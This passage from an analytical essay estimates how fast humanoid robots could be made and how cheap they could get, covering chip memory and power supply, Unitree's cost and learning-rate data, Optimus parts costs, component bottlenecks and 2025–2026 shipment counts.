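Sharma concludes that energy supply doesn't limit how much thinking machines can do, since data centres use only about 0.24 percent of the world's energy. This is reasonable for total energy, but the limit also depends on how quickly utilities can deliver that energy as electricity to particular sites. The IEA projects growth of about 88 TWh a year, so 876 TWh would take ten years of growth, even if robots got all of it. Utilities might build faster if robots were very profitable, but at one kilowatt per robot, power for remote computing looks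 harder to supply than memory.

The maker buys a robot's memory once, but the robot's computer uses electricity for as long as the robot works. If factories made 100 million robots a year and each lasted three years, the memory needed each year would stay at 21 percent of present output, while the electricity used for their remote computing would grow to 2,600 TWh a year.

Robots that compute on board avoid much of the grid problem. If 100 million robots each ran a Thor at its full 130 watts, the computers would use about 114 TWh a year, spread over all the places where the robots work. A warehouse with 100 robots would need about 43 kilowatts, before charging losses, to run their bodies and computers. One roadside fast charger for cars draws about as much. Most warehouses could get that much power without waiting for a new high-voltage line.

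### Competing with data centres

Robots and data centres often need different memory products, but manufacturers make both on the same kind of wafer. Musk plans a training cluster with 440,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips by mid-2027. If each chip has 200 GB of HBM, the cluster needs 88 million GB. The same wafer capacity could produce more than 264 million GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for about 2.7 million robots with 96 GB each. The cluster would use far more memory capacity than the whole humanoid industry does today.

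Robots and data centres can compete more directly for processors. Tesla has to decide whether an AI5 chip is worth more in a training cluster or in a robot. Robots earn little at present, so data centres would usually get the chips. That could change if software made robots good enough to do paid work.

A capable robot could still be economical with very expensive memory. Micron's DRAM sales exceeded $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. If Micron makes a quarter of the world's DRAM, and world output is about 45 billion GB a year, that comes to about $9 per GB. Prices rose during the year, so $15 per GB is a reasonable guess for late 2026. At that price, 96 GB costs about $1,440, or 7 cents per hour over a 20,000-hour working life. A tenfold price rise would add only about 65 cents an hour.

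Makers of cheaper products can't absorb such increases. Micron expects unit sales of phones and personal computers to fall by 10 percent or more in 2026, while revenue from them rises because customers who can pay more still buy expensive models. High prices thus push out the buyers who value memory least. If human-level robots arrived during a shortage, their makers could probably outbid phone makers, though they might have to wait for existing contracts to run out.

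High prices also pay for more supply. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that in the quarter ending in September, Micron's gross margin was 87 percent, so making the chips cost 13 cents per dollar of sales. Its operations generated $44 billion in cash, up from $5.7 billion a year earlier. Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its next fiscal year, nearly as much as in all of the last one, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will go into construction, mainly to add clean rooms from late 2028.

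Micron therefore has the money to expand. It invested $10.8 billion that quarter, about a quarter of the cash it earned, and intends to return all surplus cash to its shareholders over time. But construction takes years however much a company spends, and memory makers have learned to fear overbuilding. Fortune (2026) describes the usual cycle: high prices lead manufacturers to overinvest, supply floods the market, prices crash, and manufacturers cut back.

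Long-term contracts are meant to break this cycle. Micron has signed 26 agreements that oblige customers to pay for agreed amounts of memory whether or not they take it. The agreements make it less risky to build factories, but they also reserve future supply for the companies that signed. If data centre demand is still lower than expected, the factories opening in 2028 and later could create a glut, and robot makers would get cheap memory just as they expanded.

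### Terafab

Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that even the best-case output from its chip suppliers wouldn't be enough. His answer is Terafab, a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX that plans to make and package processors and memory at one site in Texas. Intel has joined the project, which plans to use Intel's 14A manufacturing process.

The first test chip is due in mid-2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* reports that Musk put "big error bars" on this date and called the schedule very aggressive. When an analyst on the same call asked whether SpaceX had ordered any EUV machines, Musk didn't answer directly. Tom's Hardware mentions unofficial reports that the first machine would arrive in mid-2027, which would leave little more than a year to install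 the equipment and get a very difficult process working. When Musk first proposed the factory, Jensen Huang of Nvidia warned that advanced chipmaking was "extremely hard" and took much more than building a plant.

Terafab's long-term target is to produce enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power. That is about 21 times the average power used by all data centres in 2024, and roughly twice the combined output of all power stations in the United States. Bernstein, a research firm, estimates that the full project would cost $5 trillion to $13 trillion, according to DonanımHaber's *Intel’in 14A çip teknolojisine ilk büyük müşteri*. By comparison, TSMC, the most experienced maker of advanced chips, is planning an Arizona complex that will cost $165 billion.

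Robots need only a tiny part of the planned output, most of which is for data centres, including some in space. At 130 watts per robot, a terawatt of chips would be enough for 7.7 billion robots, almost one for every person alive. Tesla's part of the project is a $3 billion research line that can process a few thousand wafers a month. At 3,000 a month, it could in principle make 1.8 million H100-sized chips a year, though Musk says it is meant for testing new methods rather than mass production.

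Terafab could therefore miss its target by a factor of 1,000 and still make enough processors for several million robots a year. It is less certain to solve the memory problem. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has made chips in volume, and licensing Intel's 14A process wouldn't give Terafab a way to make DRAM, which Tesla was short of in October, because 14A is a process for making processors.

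## Does a humanoid get cheap as more are made?

A robot maker with enough chips still has to build the body cheaply. Small humanoids already sell for a few thousand dollars, but full-size robots for factory work cost tens or hundreds of thousands. Todd's projection of a $10,000 robot assumes that mass production will make capable humanoids cheaper at the same rate as it did solar panels.

### Prices in late 2026

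People use four different figures for the cost of a robot. The list price is what the maker advertises, usually for the most basic version. The average selling price is revenue divided by the number of robots sold. Production cost is what the maker spends on parts, assembly and running the factory. The bill of materials covers the parts alone.

Most of the prices below come from ECNS's *Prices plummet seen in commercial, industrial sectors as production surges*. The R1 price comes from Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) and the G1 price from *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026). The conversions use 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

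| Robot | Type | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | Small, for consumers | $1,500 | List |
| Unitree R1 | Small, for consumers and developers | $4,400 | List |
| Booster K1 | Small | $4,400 | List |
| Unitree G1 | Medium, mainly for research | $13,500 | List |
| Astribot T1 | Industrial | $13,200 | List |
| Leju Kuavo | Full-size | $45,300 | Average for 2025 |

Western robots seem to cost much more. One leading developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot, according to *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026). McKinsey puts the typical product cost of a prototype at $150,000 to $500,000, and says this must fall to $20,000 to $50,000 before humanoids can compete with human labour in most industries.

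Falling list prices can exaggerate how quickly humanoids are getting cheaper. In June 2026, Unitree cut the R1's starting price from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan. But *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) gives 29,900 yuan as the price of a version called the R1 Air, so part of the cut may reflect a plainer robot.

### What the cheapest models lack

The G1 is 127 centimetres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and runs for about two hours on a charge. It has 23 to 43 joint motors, depending on the version, compared with 78 in Tesla's Optimus. McKinsey says Unitree's cheap humanoids have negligible payloads and limited safety features, which makes them better suited to demonstrations and research than to factory work.

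Small size saves a lot of money on actuators. If designers scaled the G1 up to 170 centimetres without changing its proportions, it would weigh 2.4 times as much. Its limbs would be a third longer, so the joints would need about 3.2 times the turning force just to support the robot. Lighter materials can reduce this difference, but a full-size robot also has to carry useful loads.

Cheap humanoids can't do much on their own. According to Unitree's May 2026 IPO prospectus, the company was testing its own general-purpose AI model for robots in its factory but had not yet put it into its products on a large scale. The prospectus also lists hand durability and battery life among the industry's unsolved problems.

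### Why Unitree's prices fell

Unitree provides the best evidence on whether humanoids get cheaper as more are made, because it has sold thousands and published its accounts. ECNS reports that the average selling price fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, while the average production cost fell only from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan.

The company's other figures confirm this. The prospectus gives humanoid revenue for each year, and 郑 reports the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after production costs. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* puts sales at 5 humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives 5,632 for the three years together, which leaves 5,217 for 2025. Dividing revenue by sales and then taking off the margin gives these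 results:

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price, yuan | Gross margin | Production cost, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 87.67% | 73,200 |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,700 | 69.26% | 80,400 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 166,300 | 63.18% | 61,200 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the average price fell by 427,000 yuan and the production cost by 12,000. About 97 percent of the price cut therefore came out of Unitree's gross profit per robot. If the company had kept its 2023 margin, the average humanoid would still have sold for nearly 500,000 yuan in 2025.

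Much of the drop in margin came from Unitree's shift to a lower-priced model. All five humanoids it sold in 2023 were full-size H1s. The G1 followed in May 2024, and Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* describes it as the first humanoid that Unitree delivered at scale. 郑 reports that the G1 costs less than the H1 both to buy and to make.

This shift could account for the 2025 average price even if neither model got cheaper. If every H1 sold for 593,000 yuan, every G1 sold for its base price of 85,000, and H1s made up 16 percent of sales, the average would be about 166,000 yuan, the same as in 2025. The real mix was more complicated, since many customers buy better-equipped G1s and Unitree added two more models in 2025. Still, the fall in the average price is very weak evidence of how the price of any one robot changed.

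The average production cost rose in 2024, although the G1 is cheaper to make than the H1. The H1s sold that year may have been better equipped than the first five, or the cost of those five may be unrepresentative. Comparing 2025 with 2024 avoids this problem and gives a larger saving of 24 percent, though this still includes the effect of a shift towards smaller robots.

Competition could lower prices further even if production costs stay the same. At a gross margin of 20 percent, Unitree's average humanoid would have sold for about 77,000 yuan in 2025, less than half the actual price. The prospectus warns that falling demand from robot rental companies could start a price war. In June 2026, National Business Daily's *人形机器人价格大降价* reported clearance sales of humanoids that had been priced at nearly a million yuan a year earlier. Once competition has eliminated the margins, prices can fall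 only as fast as production costs.

### What the parts of an Optimus cost

Tesla wants to sell Optimus for about $20,000. It hasn't published what the robot costs to make, so the available figures come from outside analysts.

Morgan Stanley estimated that the second-generation Optimus costs about $46,000 with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them, according to Dir.bg's *Китай затруднява плановете на Илон Мъск за хуманоидния робот Optimus*. The article doesn't explain how the bank priced each part. The gap may narrow over time, since non-Chinese suppliers could lower their prices if they made more parts.

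*Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) cites another analysis that puts the parts for the same robot at about $55,000, including $21,000 for the legs and related hardware and $9,500 for the hands. On these figures, the hands of one Optimus cost more than the average Unitree humanoid cost to make in 2025 (about $9,000).

The two estimates for a robot with Chinese parts differ by about a fifth, which is reasonable for outside estimates. Both are more than twice Tesla's target price, before assembly and profit are added. An American manufacturer's choice of suppliers matters more than the difference between the estimates. Buyers' choices are also narrowing, since Edwards says the US Federal Communications Commission has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds.

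### Measuring the learning rate

In general form, Todd's calculation for n doublings of cumulative production is

**cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n**

Turning this round gives a way to estimate the rate from past data:

**learning rate = 1 − (later cost ÷ earlier cost)^(1 ÷ n)**

Unitree's total humanoid sales grew from 5 at the end of 2023 to 5,632 at the end of 2025, just over ten doublings. Todd takes a learning rate of 20 percent from solar panels, meaning that cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling. At that rate, Unitree's production cost per robot would have fallen by about 90 percent. It fell by 16 percent, which is a learning rate of 1.7 percent.

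That figure is probably too low, because Unitree had already made thousands of four-legged robots before its first five humanoids. Those robots also use electric motors, gears and balance control. If they count as experience too, production doubled about three times instead of ten, and the learning rate rises to about 6 percent.

Four-legged robots provide a second test. Gasgoo reports that Unitree sold 2,403 of them in 2022 at an average price of 38,600 yuan, and more than 30,000 between 2022 and September 2025. By then the average price was 27,200 yuan, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*. The gross margin on these robots rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 57 percent in 2025, so costs fell faster than prices. If the margin in 2022 was the same as in 2023, the production cost per robot fell from about 21,700 to 11,800 yuan.

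| Product and period | Measure | Doublings | Total fall | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2023 to 2025 | Average price | 10.1 | 72% | 12% |
| Humanoids, 2023 to 2025 | Production cost | 10.1 | 16% | 1.7% |
| Humanoids, 2024 to 2025 | Production cost | 3.8 | 24% | 7% |
| Four-legged robots, 2022 to September 2025 | Average price | 3.6 | 30% | 9% |
| Four-legged robots, 2022 to September 2025 | Production cost | 3.6 | 46% | 15% |

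The 15 percent rate is approximate. It leaves out robots sold before 2022, and if as many were sold before 2022 as during it, the rate would be about 20 percent. Sales may also have shifted towards smaller models, which would make learning look faster than it was. Still, the estimate suggests that the cost of a walking robot can fall almost as quickly as that of solar panels once a company has made the same kind of machine for several years.

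For humanoids, the cost data support a figure closer to 5 percent, but they cover only three years of rapidly changing designs. The price data suggest 12 percent, mostly because margins fell and robots got smaller, and those changes can't keep lowering prices at that rate.

### A full-size robot after ten doublings

The industry had probably made around 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, so ten doublings would bring the total to about 20 million. The next table applies three learning rates to the two Morgan Stanley estimates and to a $300,000 robot, near the middle of McKinsey's range for prototypes.

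| Starting cost | At 5% | At 15% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46,000 (Optimus with Chinese parts) | $27,500 | $9,100 | $4,900 |
| $131,000 (Optimus without Chinese parts) | $78,400 | $25,800 | $14,100 |
| $300,000 (a prototype) | $179,600 | $59,100 | $32,200 |

The number of robots Tesla would have to make to reach its target depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose the parts for each robot cost $46,000 once Tesla has made 1,000 robots. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the parts would cost $20,000 after about 13,000 robots. At 15 percent, that would take about 35,000 robots, and at 5 percent, more than 70 million. Even then, a price of $20,000 would leave nothing for assembly or profit.

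If robots last a long time, their work costs only a little more when the cost of making them falls slowly with production. Over 20,000 hours, parts costing $27,500 add $1.38 an hour, and parts costing $4,900 add 25 cents. But if a robot lasts only 2,000 hours and works at half a person's speed, the same parts add $27.50 or $4.90 to the cost of doing what a person does in an hour.

### Why learning could be slower or faster

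A learning rate from solar panels may not apply to a machine assembled from mature parts. Guo Tao, a researcher quoted by ECNS, says that more than half of a humanoid's core components can come from electric-car suppliers. This makes the first robots cheaper, but those suppliers have already made many of the obvious savings. If they have produced 100 million similar motors, another million for robots will hardly add to their experience.

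Unitree's recent purchasing fits this explanation. According to the prospectus, the prices it paid for its main materials changed little in early 2026, except that memory and other chips became much more expensive. Its first-quarter revenue was 68 percent higher than a year earlier, so buying more didn't bring an obvious discount.

The parts that get cheaper more slowly make up a growing share of a robot's cost. Suppose half the cost of a $46,000 robot falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, and the other half falls by 5 percent. After ten doublings, the first half costs about $2,500 and the second about $13,800. The total of about $16,200 corresponds to an average learning rate of about 10 percent.

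Automating assembly would save relatively little, at least in China. Unitree hires outside firms for most of its assembly labour and paid them 68 million yuan in 2025, about a tenth of its production costs. Depreciation of its buildings and equipment was less than one percent of those costs, so spreading the cost of a production line over more robots, which Guo also mentions, can't explain much of Unitree's saving. Assembly matters more for Optimus, because it has 10,000 parts and American wages are higher.

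Better designs offer larger savings. McKinsey recommends putting each joint's motor, gears, sensor and electronics into one sealed unit, and using the same few units throughout the robot. That would reduce wiring and assembly time and let suppliers make more of each part. Smartphone makers cut costs similarly by combining dozens of components on one chip. Unitree designs and makes more than 90 percent of its core components in-house, according to ECNS, which helps explain why its robots are so cheap to produce.

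Unitree's account of its four-legged robots also supports this. Its finance chief said that better production methods had brought large savings and that cheaper purchasing had helped to some extent. Humanoid makers could save in the same ways once they stop changing their designs so often. Few companies have made some of the parts, such as roller screws and force sensors, in quantity, so the first few doublings of production could come quickly and lower the costs of those parts a great deal.

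### Why humanlike hands may not follow the same curve

The learning formula assumes that the product stays the same, but a robot that can do most manual work will need stronger joints, better sensors and much better hands than a G1. Each improvement adds cost, even as production experience reduces it.

The low price of simple robot hands is weak evidence about what a hand as strong, sensitive and durable as a person's would cost. Global Times' *Falling prices, broad use scenarios fuel Chinese adoption of humanoid robots* reports that a Chinese company, Launchybot, sells its simplest hands for less than 10,000 yuan, or about $1,500, each. The estimate for each Optimus hand is more than three times as high, and even those hands have reliability problems.

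If hands get cheaper more slowly than the rest of the robot, they could become its most expensive part. If the hands in the $55,000 breakdown got 5 percent cheaper with each doubling and everything else got 20 percent cheaper, the hands would cost $5,700 after ten doublings and the rest of the robot would cost $4,900. Every redesign could raise the cost of the hands again, because workers and suppliers would have to learn to make new parts.

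The cost of hands could also fall faster than that of other parts as more are made, since so few factories have made them in large numbers. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* describes Chinese suppliers as working on new structures, materials and manufacturing processes for robot parts. But these suppliers aim to catch up in precision, so buyers may get better parts for the same price instead of cheaper ones.

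A forecast in Unitree's prospectus is consistent with this. GGII, a Chinese market research firm, expects companies to sell about 606,000 humanoids in 2030 for $15 billion, or nearly $25,000 each. That is about what the average Unitree humanoid sold for in 2025, though the humanoids of 2030 may well be much more capable. For four-legged robots, GGII's figures work out to about 14,000 yuan each, roughly half the 2025 price.

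## How fast could robot production grow?

Cheap parts matter little if factories can make only a few thousand robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production could grow if humanoids could suddenly do most manual jobs and buyers wanted as many as they could get.

### A fast trend from a tiny base

By one estimate, humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, reaching roughly 16,000 robots in 2025. Production of four-legged robots doubled every 10 months and reached about 81,000. Robot arms are a mature product. About 570,000 are made each year, and production takes around eight years to double.

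If the growth trend in humanoids continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in this figure. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than adding half a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Those buyers could have all the robots they need long before factories and warehouses want any. On the other hand, humanoid makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, so they still have obvious ways to expand production.

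### Surges in demand during wars

Denain and Rivière also looked at cases where a sudden shock forced manufacturers to produce much more. The table shows the factor by which production grew each year before and after the shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
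| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| Small drones flown by video, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | About 1.7 |

They use 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They then suppose that demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027. By then, they assume, production has reached 200,000 a year and slowed to doubling every nine months, which means it multiplies by about 2.5 each year. The surge raises this to between 3.5 and 5.5, so three years later production is between

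**200,000 × 3.5^3 ≈ 9 million** and **200,000 × 5.5^3 ≈ 33 million a year**

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. The upper end looks too high, because it would require production to grow 5.5-fold each year, and none of the six cases grew that fast. At the growth rate of synthetic rubber, the fastest of the six, production would reach 20 million.

It's unclear whether wartime production is a good guide to how fast robot production could grow. A robot that could replace most manual workers might be worth far more than any wartime order, so companies would have more money and stronger reasons to solve each shortage. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products, and even with that power, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

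### How long factories take

Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months for a new Chinese factory, based partly on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which began trial production eight months after construction started. Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months. Western companies need two years for a new factory, but they can avoid much of that wait by converting an existing car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to electric cars.

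Tesla is now testing this with Optimus. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla took 46 days to remove the old equipment. On 21 October, Tesla announced that production had begun on the new high-volume lines. The changeover took less than six months, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range.

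But Musk estimates that Tesla is still at least a year away from making 20,000 robots a week. Electrek points out that Tesla's Cybertruck also took more than a year to get from first production to meaningful volume, although Tesla already knew how to make cars. Denain and Rivière treat most of 2028 as building time and assume about two years of full-speed production after that. Tesla's experience suggests that this is optimistic, at least for a company's first humanoid factory.

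They estimate the floor space from RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility's target is 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. Denain and Rivière assume that it will manage 60 percent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car factory. Ten million robots a year would then need about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. (The Texas factory already has more than 10 million square feet of floor, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026), so 11 might be enough.)

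This estimate depends on a production target that Agility is far from meeting. Its RoboFab factory makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, at most a twelfth of the number Denain and Rivière assume.

They expect these factories to need about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Scaling up RoboFab's planned staff of 500 would give nearly 800,000 workers, though large factories should need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 would be far fewer than the number of workers ten million capable robots could replace.

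### Which parts run out first

For each part, Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world's present production could supply:

**humanoids per year = parts made per year ÷ parts per humanoid**

Suppliers make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in their parts list uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and the robot uses four, which again gives 500,000. These are the lowest ceilings for any part:

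| Part | Humanoids a year from present world production |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Force/torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Supplies of cameras, ordinary bearings, batteries and wiring are far from limiting production. The ceilings in the table are too high in one respect, because they assume that humanoid makers get every part, leaving none for robot arms and other machines. If other buyers kept four fifths of the planetary reducers, there would be enough for only 100,000 humanoids. But Denain and Rivière think their production figures for several other parts are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little data.

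McKinsey worries more about strain wave gears and roller screws, but the two rankings are compatible because Denain and Rivière measure how many parts suppliers make today, while McKinsey judges how hard it would be to make more. Planetary and cycloidal reducers would probably run short first, but their makers could expand production fastest. The supply of strain wave gears would then limit production to about a million humanoids a year, and that limit would be harder to raise.

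Even without a surge, Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for about 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a surge, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million. They point to Chinese suppliers, which accept low profits, invest aggressively and are close enough to their customers to improve designs quickly.

### What better hands would do to demand

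The robot in this parts list doesn't have very dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière say the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand. McKinsey counts 50 across both hands, which fits better with the 22 independent movements per hand that Yeniçağ reports in *20 bin dolarlık gelecek*.

The basic robot uses 22 reducers, 12 of which are strain wave gears. If each of the 50 hand actuators also needed a strain wave gear, the robot would use 62, and current production of these gears would supply about 190,000 robots a year instead of a million. If each hand had 50 actuators, current production would supply about 107,000.

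Designers could use other kinds of gear in the fingers, so this is only a rough guide. But finger gears are much smaller than those in a hip or shoulder, and the factories that make the large ones might not be able to switch to small ones. Denain and Rivière don't expect finger gears to delay the first big wave of orders, which they think will come from warehouses and light manufacturing, where simpler hands are good enough.

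### The range for 2030

Combining factories and parts, Denain and Rivière give these ranges for the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027:

| Humanoids per year | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simpler robots |

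These estimates leave out robots building robots and very capable AI running the expansion, either of which could make production grow faster. They assume throughout that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers do the work.

They expect robots to help build factories and other robots only after the first few waves of production. Their labour figures support this. If 120,000 people can run factories that make ten million robots a year, a shortage of workers doesn't limit production, so replacing workers with robots wouldn't speed it up much at first.

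AI management could matter sooner, for example by helping suppliers set up production lines and find faults. The scenario leaves it out, which is a little odd because AI that could do most manual jobs would probably be useful to engineers too. The ranges are therefore best read as estimates for a world in which robots improve a lot but manufacturers work much as they do now. Todd's guess of a 2- to 10-fold speed-up suggests how much AI management might change these estimates.

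### Why another estimate is a hundred times higher

Todd thinks converted car factories could make a billion robots a year within five years, 100 to 200 times as many as the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Their estimate stops three years after the surge, which explains part of the difference. If production reached 10 million by then and tripled in each of the next two years, it would be 90 million, about one-eleventh of Todd's figure.

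Most of the remaining gap comes from Todd's conversion by mass, which turns each car into about nine robots. Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures imply that a factory would make about as many humanoids as cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would produce about 80 million robots a year, even with no losses. A commenter on Todd's essay also objected that people would still want cars, especially if factories made fewer of them.

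The supply of parts would also limit production. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times what suppliers make today. Counting parts is therefore a better guide to the first few years than Todd's calculation, which is more useful for the long run because it shows that the car industry already handles more than enough material for hundreds of millions of robots a year.

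### Capacity, output, shipments and work

News reports often confuse production capacity, output, shipments and the number of robots doing paid work. Capacity is what a production line could make at full speed, output is what it actually makes, and shipments are the robots that leave for customers.

Tesla's capacity, production, shipments and factory use of robots differ widely. Musk says the Fremont line can build a million robots a year, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026). In August 2026 Tesla made several hundred a week, a rate of perhaps 20,000 a year. It doesn't ship any to outside customers yet. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Tesla keeps most of them for testing, training and collecting data. The few that work in its factories do specific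 programmed tasks in supervised areas.

Several organisations count shipments across the industry:

| Period | Source of the count | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | About 13,000 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | About 16,000 installed |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | More than 22,000 |
| First half of 2026 | Chinese industry committee | More than 40,000, from China alone |
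| Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint | More than 16,000 |

The committee's figure comes from Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). It is about twice as high as the others, perhaps because the committee defines humanoids more broadly.

Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times its figure for 2025. At that rate, shipments double roughly every seven months, only a little slower than the earlier trend. To reach the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, shipments would have to triple from their third-quarter rate in about 16 months, which looks realistic.

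Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and data collection. Another 19 percent went to services such as guiding visitors, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. Manufacturing and warehouses together received about 4,000 robots, and in December Counterpoint still described the use of humanoids there as trials.

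Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms may classify robots differently, since a robot rented for a show is arguably in commercial use. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to have about 1,000 robots in a Chinese theme park chain by the end of the year. Those robots may earn money, but they are weak evidence that humanoids can replace manual workers.

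### Company targets and deliveries

The 2025 figures in this table are Omdia's, as reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) and Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures for AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech combine Counterpoint's half-year figures with its third-quarter market shares.

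| Company | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 5,168 | About 14,300 |
| Unitree (China) | 4,200 | About 11,200 |
| UBTech (China) | 1,000 | About 4,100 |
| Figure, Agility and Tesla (US) | 150 to 500 each | Fewer than 600 in the first half from all non-Chinese makers together |

These counts are approximate. Unitree sold about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, judging by its own accounts, which is a quarter more than Omdia's figure. Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot, which total about 19,500 since the start of 2025, are closer to the company's own count. AgiBot says it had made 20,000 in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

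Tesla has missed its targets by a wide margin. In January 2025 Musk said it would build 10,000 robots that year, but a year later he spoke of several hundred, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) recounts. Gizmochina (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that Tesla had about 5 percent of the 2025 market, which implies around 800 robots.

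In early September 2026, supply chain reports projected that Tesla would reach 2,500 robots a week by the end of the year, but by late September its managers were reportedly aiming for just over 1,000. At Tesla's annual meeting, Musk said he expected a useful robot to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

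Reaching 20,000 a week would require making robots roughly 40 to 70 times as fast as in August. A single production line can grow faster than a whole industry, but it still needs parts. If Optimus used the mix of gears in Denain and Rivière's parts list, making a million robots a year would require twice the world's current production of planetary and cycloidal reducers.

Tesla's plan to make 10 million robots a year in Texas looks even less realistic. The company has applied to add 5.2 million square feet there, which Optimus would share with a chip factory and other projects. Even if Optimus used all of that space, Tesla could make about 470,000 robots a year at an annual rate of 0.09 robots per square foot.

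Chinese companies have done better. UBTech raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, although much of its recent growth came from a new lifelike model for reception desks and exhibitions. Some forecasts have been too low. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 humanoids in 2026. If Chinese makers kept at least four fifths of the market, they had passed that number by September.

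Chinese makers accounted for more than 97 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* (2026) reports that the United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoids. If the ban lasts, American employers will depend on companies that each made only a few hundred robots in 2025.

### From yearly production to a workforce

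Todd writes that billions of people do physical work, as do Denain and Rivière. If we assume a round figure of two billion manual workers, 1 percent is 20 million and 10 percent is 200 million.

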